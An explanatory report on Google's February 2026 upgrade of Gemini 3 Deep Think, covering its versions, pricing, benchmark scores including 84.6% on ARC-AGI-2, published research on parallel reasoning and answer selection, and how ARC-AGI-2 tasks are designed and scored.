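# Google's February 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think and its 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2

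## What Google released in February 2026

Deep Think is a mode of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for hard questions in science, mathematics and engineering. In this mode the model uses far more computation on each question than on an ordinary reply and explores several lines of reasoning at once. On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded version under the existing name, Gemini 3 Deep Think. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive plan for individuals, could use it that day in the Gemini app. Google also invited scientists, engineers and companies to apply for access so that they could use it in their own software.

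Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, presents the upgrade as a research tool. The company worked on it with scientists, aiming at problems that often have no single correct answer and whose data are messy or incomplete. Most of the evidence in the announcement, however, comes from tests whose answers can be marked right or wrong. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Its estimated rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces was 3455. Google also reported gold-medal-level results on the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics, physics and chemistry, though only on the written sections in physics and chemistry. The announcement also includes three short accounts of early use, from a mathematician at Rutgers University,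 a laboratory at Duke University and a hardware lead at Google.

Gemini 3 and its main rivals are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The computation a model uses to work through these steps and answer is called inference compute. Using more of it often improves the same model's answers, and Deep Think is Google's way of using a lot of it.

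### Versions of the mode

Google announced Deep Think at its I/O developer conference in May 2025 and released it to Ultra subscribers on 1 August 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Shortly before the release, a related model had reached the gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but it took hours on hard problems. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes the version for subscribers as faster, more practical for daily use and at bronze-medal level on the same problems. VentureBeat reported that Google gave the full gold-medal model to a group of mathematicians to try. Because the Deep Think name has covered models of quite different strength from the beginning, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

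Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and previewed a Deep Think mode for it. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Google's AI laboratory, reported the mode's first scores. It scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 with code execution, and 93.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that is not among the February results. Google delayed the mode's release for some weeks for more safety evaluation and feedback from outside testers.

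The December version of Gemini 3 Deep Think reached Ultra subscribers on 4 December 2025. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, repeated the November scores on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 and attributed them to parallel thinking, in which the model pursues several hypotheses at once. To use it, users chose "Deep Think" in the prompt bar and Gemini 3 Pro from the model menu. The new mode completely replaced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Android Central's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is Google's 'most advanced reasoning feature'*.

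Google released the February version ten weeks after the December version. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 7.4 percentage points and the score on ARC-AGI-2 by 39.5, a very uneven improvement for a single upgrade.

On 19 February 2026, a week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that the February version of Deep Think runs on. The announcement of 12 February had not mentioned it. Google later renamed the mode to match, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists the February scores under the new name, still dated February 2026. Zenken's subscriber guide, *Gemini Usage Limits Explained* (2026), already used "Deep Think 3.1" in March, but in June Google was still advertising "3 Pro Deep Think" in its list of Ultra benefits. When used after 12 February, all of these names seem to refer to the same upgrade.

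As of early December 2026, the February version still appears to be the newest Deep Think that Google has named. The evidence for this is good up to early October, when the Gemini app still offered 3.1 Pro as its "advanced reasoning" model (TechRadar, *Google is changing which models you can access*), but weaker after that. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to paying subscribers on 13 October (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*) and Gemini 4 Carbon to Ultra subscribers on 10 November. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Carbon uses extra tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) to explore a problem and check its own work, which overlaps a good deal with the purpose of Deep Think.

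Google's documentation would normally mention a Deep Think built on Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of short documents that describe how the company designed and tested each model, has entries up to 5 November 2026 but none for a newer Deep Think. The index also has no separate card for the December or February version, so the missing entry is weak evidence that no newer version exists. Google could have moved the app's Deep Think option to a newer base model without renaming it.

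### Access and price

In February 2026, ordinary users needed an Ultra subscription, at $249.99 a month, to use Deep Think. VentureBeat reported that price in August 2025, along with an introductory rate of $124.99 for the first three months, and Zenken's guide listed both figures again in March 2026.

The subscription included ten Deep Think prompts a day. According to Google's help page in April 2026, the same subscriber could send up to 500 prompts a day to the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro, fifty times as many, which gives a rough idea of how much computing power Deep Think needed. Search Engine Journal had reported the same Deep Think limit in September 2025, before the upgrade. A subscriber who used every Deep Think prompt in a 30-day month paid about 83 cents for each, though a subscription price is a poor guide to what an answer cost Google to produce.

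Deep Think also had a smaller context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once: 192,000 tokens, compared with a million for the ordinary models on the same plan. Google estimates that a million tokens is up to 1,500 pages, so Deep Think could take in just under 300. That is plenty for a research paper but too little for a large codebase or a large collection of papers.

These limits made it slow for outsiders to check Google's numbers. The Codeforces figure, for example, comes from 222 problems, which would take one subscriber more than three weeks to enter at ten a day. Large-scale testing needed the API, which lets a program send questions to a model and collect its answers. Google first offered Deep Think through the API in the February release, and only to "select" applicants. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the early access programme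 ran through Vertex AI, the Google cloud service that companies use to build with its models.

Google has since changed Deep Think's usage limits and lowered the price of access. On 17 May 2026 it replaced fixed daily limits with limits based on computation, which refresh every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. Long or complicated prompts now use more of the allowance than simple ones, and Deep Think is among the features that use it up fastest. Li (2026), in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access*, reported that Google extended Deep Think to its mid-priced plan, AI Pro, in October. AI Pro then cost $19.99 a month and Ultra $99.99, according to Sharma (2026), in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change*. The lowest monthly price for access to Deep Think had fallen to about a twelfth of its February level.

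It is less clear how much Deep Think use that money buys. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Ultra subscribers had noticed much lower quotas since the start of the month. One user put the drop at 40%.

### The February results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Google published nine results for the February version on eight benchmarks, since Humanity's Last Exam appears twice, once without tools and once with web search and code execution. It listed them alongside results for its own Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The scores below come from Google DeepMind's product page. The last column is based on the company's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a short methods document that accompanied the release. A dash marks a result that Google left out.

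| Benchmark | Deep Think, February version | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Who computed the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 84.6% | 31.1% | 68.8% | 52.9% | ARC Prize, for all four models |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 48.4% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 34.5% | Google for Deep Think; Scale AI for Gemini 3 Pro; Anthropic and OpenAI for their own models |
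| Humanity's Last Exam, search and code execution | 53.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 45.5% | Google for the Gemini models; Anthropic and OpenAI for their own |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.5% | 81.0% | 73.9% | 79.5% | Google for the Gemini models; Anthropic and OpenAI for their own |
| International Math Olympiad 2025 | 81.5% | 14.3% | — | 71.4% | Google, for all models shown |
| Codeforces (a rating, as in chess) | 3455 | 2512 | 2352 | — | Google, for all models shown |
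| International Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 87.7% | 76.3% | 71.6% | 70.5% | Google, for all four models |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50.5% | 39.5% | 17.1% | 41.0% | Google, for all four models |
| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 82.8% | 69.6% | — | 72.0% | Google, for all models shown |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, confirmed the 84.6% in the first row. No other row has been verified by its test's organiser. Google measured the February version's other scores itself. (For MMMU-Pro, the methods document does not identify who ran the Gemini models, but nothing in it points to anyone else.) This is standard practice among AI companies, and there is no particular reason to think the scores are wrong. Still, it means that a company that wants a high score also chooses the settings, the number of attempts and the grading method. Google did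 bring in independent experts to check olympiad answers, but they checked only the marking, not how Google ran the model.

The rivals' scores should also be read with some caution, because Google ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 itself, through their makers' APIs, for five of the nine rows. Claude returned empty responses on the mathematics and chemistry olympiads, and connections to GPT-5.2 kept timing out on Codeforces, so Google DeepMind dropped those results. The programming lead that looks most impressive is therefore over only one outside competitor. For Humanity's Last Exam and MMMU-Pro, Google used the scores that the rivals' developers had published, at the highest reasoning setting where such a score existed.

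The February version of Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, so the table's Gemini 3 Pro column does not show the same model without Deep Think. The increase from 31.1% to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 reflects both a better base model and more inference compute, and the table does not show how much each contributed.

The size of the lead also varies widely between benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, the February version led the next-best model by 15.8 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it led Claude Opus 4.6 by 8.4 points without tools, but by only 0.3 when both could search the web and run code. On MMMU-Pro, it beat the much cheaper Gemini 3 Pro by half a point. The Decoder inferred from this result that the upgrade had improved abstract reasoning much more than image handling. That seems reasonable, although a single benchmark is limited evidence.

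Eight of the nine results are pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. For some of the smaller tests, Google averaged several full runs, which reduces noise in the score without giving the model extra chances. The CMT-Benchmark scores are instead pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of eight attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. A problem that it solves one time in ten therefore has a 57% chance of being counted as solved. All four models had eight attempts, so the ranking on this benchmark is fair, but the 50.5% score is not the rate at which the model solves these problems in a single attempt.

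Contamination can also make a score overstate a model's ability. If test questions, their answers or close variants of them appear in the training data, the model can partly recall what it should be working out. ARC Prize keeps the tasks behind the 84.6% unpublished, but the olympiad problems in the table had been public since the summer of 2025, and the Codeforces problems came from contests held between April and October of that year. A model with web search could also look up a question during the test. For the runs on Humanity's Last Exam with search, Google blocked sites likely to hold the benchmark's answers, such as Hugging Face, where researchers share models and test sets.

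## How Deep Think uses extra computation

Google has outlined how Deep Think uses its extra computation, but not in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Its fullest account covers Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, two versions before the February upgrade. Researchers elsewhere have published full details of similar systems and tested when the extra computation helps. Their work is the best available guide to how Deep Think probably works.

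### What Google has disclosed

An ordinary reasoning model follows one line of thought from question to answer. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it said the mode generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and can revise or combine them before answering. The mode also gives the model more time to think. Eleven days earlier, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) had described the olympiad version in much the same way.

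Google also trained the 2.5 model to use this setup. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving, plus a curated collection of high-quality solutions to math problems. Google writes that it "provided access to" this collection, which could mean that the model trained on the solutions or that it could consult them while answering, though the card puts them under training data. For the olympiad version, Google also added general hints on olympiad problems to the model's instructions.

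Some of the training data came from AlphaProof, Google's 2024 system for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to a Google representative cited in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, suspects that Google also used training data from its geometry system AlphaGeometry, because Deep Think relies less on coordinates in geometry problems than other models do. Google has not confirmed this.

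The most concrete description is of a version that Google entered in a university programming contest in September 2025. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then used all the attempts to improve their solutions. The agents in that system therefore shared information while working in parallel. Subscribers had what Lin and Cheng call a "lightweight" version, which may have worked differently.

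Google has not disclosed how many lines of reasoning Deep Think runs, whether the number varies with the question, how the lines exchange information in the product, or how the mode arrives at one final answer. It could take a vote, have a model judge the candidates, or write a new answer that merges them. Google has published even less about the February version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the number of scored attempts on each benchmark, but not the number of lines within each attempt. A single attempt, as in pass@1, includes every line that Deep Think explores before it replies.

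### The link to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The February version of Deep Think is a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, not a separately trained model. Outsiders do not seem to have known this for the first week. Google's newest Pro model was then Gemini 3 Pro, so it was natural to assume that Deep Think ran on it and to credit the whole improvement to extra computation. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls believing that Google had only built a better scaffold, the software that calls a model repeatedly and organises its work. Noam Brown of OpenAI based an argument about safety testing on the same assumption.

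On 19 February, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* introduced the new model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think. The software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that Deep Think had been the public's first look at the 3.1 family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) more clearly treats Deep Think as a setting, reporting tests of the model "with and without Deep Think mode". Google described additional training for the 2.5 version of Deep Think but has mentioned none for this one.

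Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so most of the February Deep Think's gain over Gemini 3 Pro came with the newer base model.

### From many attempts to one answer

A system that thinks in parallel has to generate candidate answers, compare or criticise them, revise the weak ones and select one to submit. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, published a complete design of this kind, built at the Chinese company ByteDance for contest programming. At its largest setting it works as follows:

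1. **Generate.** The model writes 16 solutions to the problem, each without sight of the others.
2. **Criticise.** The same model checks each solution eight times, giving its reasoning and a verdict of right or wrong each time. If all eight verdicts are favourable, work on that line stops.
3. **Revise.** Otherwise the system picks one of the unfavourable verdicts at random, and the model rewrites the solution with that criticism in front of it. The new solution goes back to step 2, for up to 16 rounds.
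4. **Select.** The system collects every solution from every line and round, and submits the one with the most favourable verdicts. In a tie it prefers the earlier round, because a mistaken criticism can lead the model to spoil a correct solution.

Each line in this design runs without access to the others, unlike the agents in Google's contest system. *ParaThinker* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a model to write one answer from several of its own lines. On average, this was more accurate than a majority vote, by 4.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0% for one with 7 billion. Google's phrase "combining different ideas" could describe either a merging step like ParaThinker's or a revision step that draws on several lines.

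The case for making many attempts rests on the same arithmetic as the pass@8 scores on CMT-Benchmark. For any number *k* of independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the formula is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 8, this gives 1 − 0.6<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.983, so a model that gets the problem wrong 60% of the time has a 98.3% chance of producing at least one right answer in eight attempts.

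Extra attempts help less on real tests, because *p* differs from problem to problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that range up to research level. One run solved 29% of the problems. If every problem had had a 29% chance of being solved on each attempt, eight runs together would have solved about 94%. They solved 43%, and all 32 runs together solved 46%. The model could solve some problems almost every time and others practically never. Epoch AI then tried ten of the problems left unsolved after all 32 runs another 100 times each, without success.

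### Why selection is the bottleneck

A correct candidate answer helps only if the system submits it. Majority voting is the simplest way to choose, and it works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are all different, the correct answer gets the most votes. But if 50% of its attempts make the same mistake, that mistake usually gets the most votes, and adding more attempts makes this more likely.

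Epoch AI ran Gemini 2.5 Deep Think ten times on a hard problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The correct answer is 2, but Deep Think answered 1 nine times. Each of those nine answers had already been through whatever selection Deep Think does internally, so a vote over more runs would not have helped. Voting also requires answers that a system can compare, such as numbers, but two correct proofs or programs can look completely different.

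Alternatively, the system can check each candidate answer. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from a model that is right 40% of the time, it accepts 36 of the 40 right answers and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. If the system makes eight attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, at least one attempt is right 98.3% of the time, but the submitted answer is right only about 75% of the time.

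The same checker does much worse on harder problems. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the checker accepts 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones out of every 100, so an accepted answer is right a third of the time. Parallel thinking is meant for questions that a model usually gets wrong, which are the questions where it most needs an accurate checker.

A model tends to repeat its own misjudgements, so checking each answer several times helps less than it would if the checker's mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, requiring two acceptances instead of one would raise the 75% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues tested repeated checking with eight solutions per problem and no revision. Going from one verdict per solution to eight raised the share of problems solved from 43% to 48%, while a perfect selector would have reached 54%. They concluded that the main limit was the model's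 ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, not the number of verdicts.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, found that parallel thinking with poor selection can be worse than no parallel thinking. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, then chose one of their own three to submit. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of the 500 cases, but the models submitted a correct one in only 376. They had solved 419 when they answered each problem just once.

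Most of the loss occurred because the judging step often returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in those cases, the number of correct submissions rose to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests printed with each problem gave 453, nearly the maximum possible from the available programs, and used less computation than having the model judge. Mathematics problems have no such tests to run, and models sometimes chose wrong answers. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer for 38 of 60 problems but submitted it for only 30, choosing a wrong candidate for the other eight.

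These results suggest that Deep Think should gain most on tasks where answers can be checked reliably with little computation, such as programming. They also suggest that the way it selects an answer, which is unpublished, matters at least as much as the number of lines of reasoning it runs.

### More lines or longer ones

A model can use extra computation to pursue more lines of reasoning or to do more work on each one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 456 hard problems from programming competitions, using a 36-billion-parameter model they had trained both to write solutions and to judge them.

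| Method | Tokens per problem (approximate) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no checking | 60,000 | 34% |
| Several parallel solutions, best one selected | 160,000 | 45% |
| One solution, repeatedly checked and revised | 160,000 | 49% |
| One solution, checked and revised until gains stop | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 lines, each with up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revising one solution was more efficient than generating several at every token budget tested. But revision stopped helping at around 500,000 tokens, and only adding more lines of solution raised the score further. Returns fell steeply, with the first eightfold increase in tokens adding 21 percentage points and the next fifteenfold increase adding 6.

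Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, also found that sequential work did better. They gave five open models the same number of tokens either for independent attempts with a vote or for attempts that built on earlier ones. Across three reasoning benchmarks, building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of the configurations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks made up of a long series of dependent steps, where voting helps little if every answer is likely to contain a mistake. Voting over many quick answers from Google's small open model Gemma 3 gave only a marginal improvement, far less than letting the model reason step by step with the same number of tokens.

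*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite. With 16,000 tokens available, parallel lines of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than a single line that the researchers kept prompting to wait and think more. Past a certain length, the extra thinking lowered accuracy.

The experiments probably disagree because "sequential" covers quite different methods. Telling a model to keep thinking gives it no new information, so it may well replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In Zhang and colleagues' system, each revision starts from a specific criticism by a model trained to criticise. Revising after criticism doesn't always help, though. Yang and colleagues had two models without such training criticise and revise their answers once, and the average change was less than a percentage point in both mathematics and programming.

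Parallel lines of reasoning have a clear advantage for a product like Deep Think because they can run at the same time. Sixteen lines on sixteen sets of chips take little longer than one, and subscribers care more about how long they wait than how many tokens the model uses. Google's descriptions mention both parallel exploration and revision over time, which suggests that Deep Think combines the two, as the best published systems do.

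How soon the gains flatten depends heavily on the model and the task. ParaThinker's small models gained nothing from extending a single line of reasoning beyond 32,000 tokens. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that an open model with 30 billion parameters improved from 40.7 to 53.4 on a set of olympiad proofs over five rounds of checking and revising. The largest study of leading models is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual allowance. Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, while the extra tokens helped less on other benchmarks. Newer models generally gained more from the largest budgets.

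Part of that rise came from feedback that a Deep Think user cannot give. In half of the runs, the system marked each of the model's submissions as correct or incorrect, which removed the selection problem. This feedback made a particularly large difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that parallel attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in which the model acts on a computer and each action changes what it can do next. An agent that has deleted a file, for example, cannot simply discard that attempt and use a better one. Yang and colleagues saw some of the same difficulty when they had a model operating simulated apps review its progress every two steps, and its successes fell from 78 to 55 out of 160.

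### What the extra computation adds to Deep Think

Few published comparisons exist between Deep Think and its base model, and none isolates the effect of the extra computation. The cleanest is in Google DeepMind's model card for the 2.5 version, which gives scores for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. Deep Think's scores were higher on Humanity's Last Exam (34.8%, up from 21.6%), the programming test LiveCodeBench (87.6%, up from 74.2%) and the American school mathematics contest AIME (99.2%, up from 88.0%). These gains are large, but they reflect both the extra computation and the additional reinforcement learning that Deep Think had received.

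Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, come closer to separating the effect of extra compute from that of a better model. They varied the inference compute of the January 2026 version and had human experts grade the results. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, the score rose steadily with compute to about 90%. The graph uses a logarithmic scale for compute, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor. The January version also consistently beat the July 2025 version across the range of compute, which means that Google had improved the model and not merely given it more compute.

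On Google's harder, internal set of PhD-level exercises, the score rose unevenly from zero to about 38%. Aletheia, a research agent that adds its own checking loop to Deep Think, scored higher on both sets with less computation. This is further evidence that better checking can help more than additional lines of reasoning.

Epoch AI's evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the most thorough from outside Google. Google commissioned it, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Deep Think had no API then, so four evaluators entered all 350 FrontierMath problems into the Gemini app by hand over several days. Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 10% in the hardest, both records at the time. Epoch AI attributed the progress mainly to better background knowledge and more precise calculation, and saw less evidence of creativity.

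Neither lead lasted long. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's comparable high-compute mode, GPT-5 Pro, solved one more of the hardest problems than Deep Think, too small a difference to mean much. On the lower tiers, the single GPT-5 run described above matched Deep Think's 29% at a medium reasoning setting. Epoch AI ran the two models with different software, so the tie is approximate, but it suggests that a rival with a stronger base model can do as well with much less computation.

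The evaluators also gave Deep Think two olympiad problems from 2024, ten times each, and it never produced a valid solution to either. In four of the ten tries at one problem, it reached the correct final number through completely wrong reasoning, which a test that marks only final answers would have counted as success. The problems were public before the model's training data ended, so a correct solution could have come from memory, but the failures are still informative. Deep Think even got a school-level question wrong. Asked how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed for 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each, it divided the total weight by 2,000 and answered three. The correct answer is four, because each truck can carry only 26 whole stones.

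Extra computation did not help on every task in the February version either. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, Deep Think gave considerably worse results for the money spent, and the testers found no sign of greater ability even with large amounts of inference compute. Cyberattacks usually require many steps on a computer, and McFadyen and colleagues found parallel attempts least useful for that kind of task.

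## What ARC-AGI-2 tests and how it is scored

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. ARC-AGI stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of grids, usually three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid (the input) into the second (the output) in every pair. The solver then sees a new input and has to draw the output the rule would produce. Grids are up to 30 cells on each side, and each cell has one of ten colours.

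ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy example with four-cell grids. Each input has one coloured cell, and in the output that colour fills the whole grid. Three examples in three colours make the rule obvious, and the solver applies it to a fourth colour. Real tasks have the same format but much harder rules.

### One public task, step by step

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the test. The paper on its second version, *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), opens with a public task numbered e3721c99. Its grids contain grey shapes, some with holes in them, and a set of coloured rectangles that also have holes. A person might solve it like this:

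1. Compare the first input with its output. The grey shapes have taken on colours.
2. Work out what decides each shape's new colour. It turns out to be the number of holes.
3. Find out which number goes with which colour. The coloured rectangles are a legend: if the red one has two holes, for instance, grey shapes with two holes turn red.
4. Check this rule against the other example pairs.
5. In the test grid, count the holes in each grey shape, look up the colour and recolour the shape.

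No leading AI system could solve this task when ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. The systems checked for symmetry and mirroring, and even identified which elements were connected, but they did not treat the rectangles as symbols.

Applying the rule is also difficult, not just finding it. In *Building an ARC-2 Solver*, Ray gave several models the correct rule for this task and asked them only to apply it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it got almost every shape wrong when given the grids as text. After Ray added sharper images and had the model describe its plan before drawing, its answer was 92.4% similar to the correct grid. That would still score zero because every cell must be correct.

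The format of the grid probably explains some of these errors. People see a picture, while a language model usually gets rows of digits, one digit for each colour. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the same grids in several text and image formats. The model located cells more accurately with text, though it sometimes placed them one row or column off. With images, it mistook single cells for larger blocks. On the one task where they tested complete solutions, combining text and images raised the median share of correct cells from about 0.5 to 0.69. A low score on ARC-AGI-2 can therefore reflect poor perception as well as poor reasoning, at least for models of that generation.

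### What the test is meant to measure

Chollet published the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given limited knowledge and experience. On most exams, a model that has read a great deal can do well by recalling similar questions. Chollet wanted a test where that would not help, so every task follows a different rule. The tasks require no language or specialist facts, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

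The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 20% in 2020 to only about 34% in early 2024, while language models grew more than 10,000-fold. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 a task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 a task.

By then the first version also had known flaws. Together, entrants to the 2020 contest had solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible programs. Four competitions had used the same 100 hidden tasks. The organisers had given out roughly 10,000 scores on them, and each score could reveal a little about the answers. The public tasks were also easier than the hidden ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the 2020 winning program scored 39% on public tasks but 17% on a new hidden set.

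For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize removed from the evaluation sets every task that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest. The new tasks generally have larger grids and more objects, and Chollet and colleagues designed many of them around specific weaknesses of AI systems.

One weakness was in combining several rules. In one public task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects outside it and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to place them in order.

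Task 1ae2feb7, whose rule Santilli explains on a personal website, shows how simple rules can interfere with each other. A vertical red line divides the grid. For each row, the solver counts the cells of each colour to the left of the line, then repeats that colour to the right at intervals equal to the count, starting in the first column after the line. If a row has three orange cells and, nearer the line, two blue ones, orange goes in columns 1, 4, 7 and 10, and blue in columns 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Where they overlap, the colour nearer the line covers the other, leaving orange only in columns 4 and 10. Someone who got both intervals right but missed the overlap rule could still fail the task.

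AI systems also struggled with symbols whose meaning they had to infer, as in the task with the legend, and with rules that depend on context. In one task with a context-dependent rule, the colour of the shapes' outlines determines the side of the grid where the solver stacks them.

Some tasks seem to weaken the claim that core knowledge is enough. Wen and colleagues describe one with L-shaped "laser guns" whose beams bounce off coloured mirrors and change colour. The beams cross in the test grids but never in the examples, so the solver has to know or guess that light beams pass through each other. That is everyday knowledge for an adult, but probably not for every four-year-old.

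### Task sets and scoring

ARC-AGI-2 has four sets of tasks.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone | Teaching the format and the core knowledge; difficulty varies widely |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize, and companies' systems when it tests their models | Official scores for commercial models; live competition rankings |
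| Private evaluation | 120 | A few trusted people | Final competition scores |

ARC Prize matched the three evaluation sets for difficulty, so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between them. If a system does much better on the public set than on the semi-private one, its developers have probably tuned it to the public tasks. The semi-private tasks have only limited protection, because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test its model.

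A solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and one must match the correct answer exactly, including the grid's dimensions. ARC Prize allows the second attempt because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and others may contain mistakes. Official scores are therefore pass@2, which is slightly more lenient than the single-attempt scoring Google reported for most other benchmarks in February.

About a third of the tasks that ARC Prize tried out on people had more than one test grid, and ARC Prize describes two ways to score such tasks. Its data page, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, counts a task as solved only if every test grid is right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* averages over test grids, so partly solved tasks earn some credit. The leaderboard seems to give partial credit too, because solving 101 of the 120 tasks would give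 84.2% and solving 102 would give 85.0%, so Deep Think could not have scored 84.6% on whole tasks alone.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

Any company can test its model on the public tasks and publish the result. ARC Prize calls a score verified only when it has run the test itself on hidden tasks, because developers often use different tasks and prompts when they produce their own scores.

ARC Prize's late-2026 testing policy requires companies to agree not to keep any data from the test. ARC Prize runs the semi-private set only once. It gives the model no web search or code execution by default, and says it will declare any exception. The policy does not cover cases where a company's own system runs code before replying, which could matter for Deep Think because it used code execution for its November 2025 score.

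A run may cost at most $10,000, or about $83 a task. ARC Prize calculates the cost from the prices ordinary customers pay. Deep Think cost $77.16 a task in late 2025, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). At that rate, 120 tasks would cost about $9,260, so a much more expensive version would not have qualified under the current limit. Tasks that a model doesn't finish count as wrong, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

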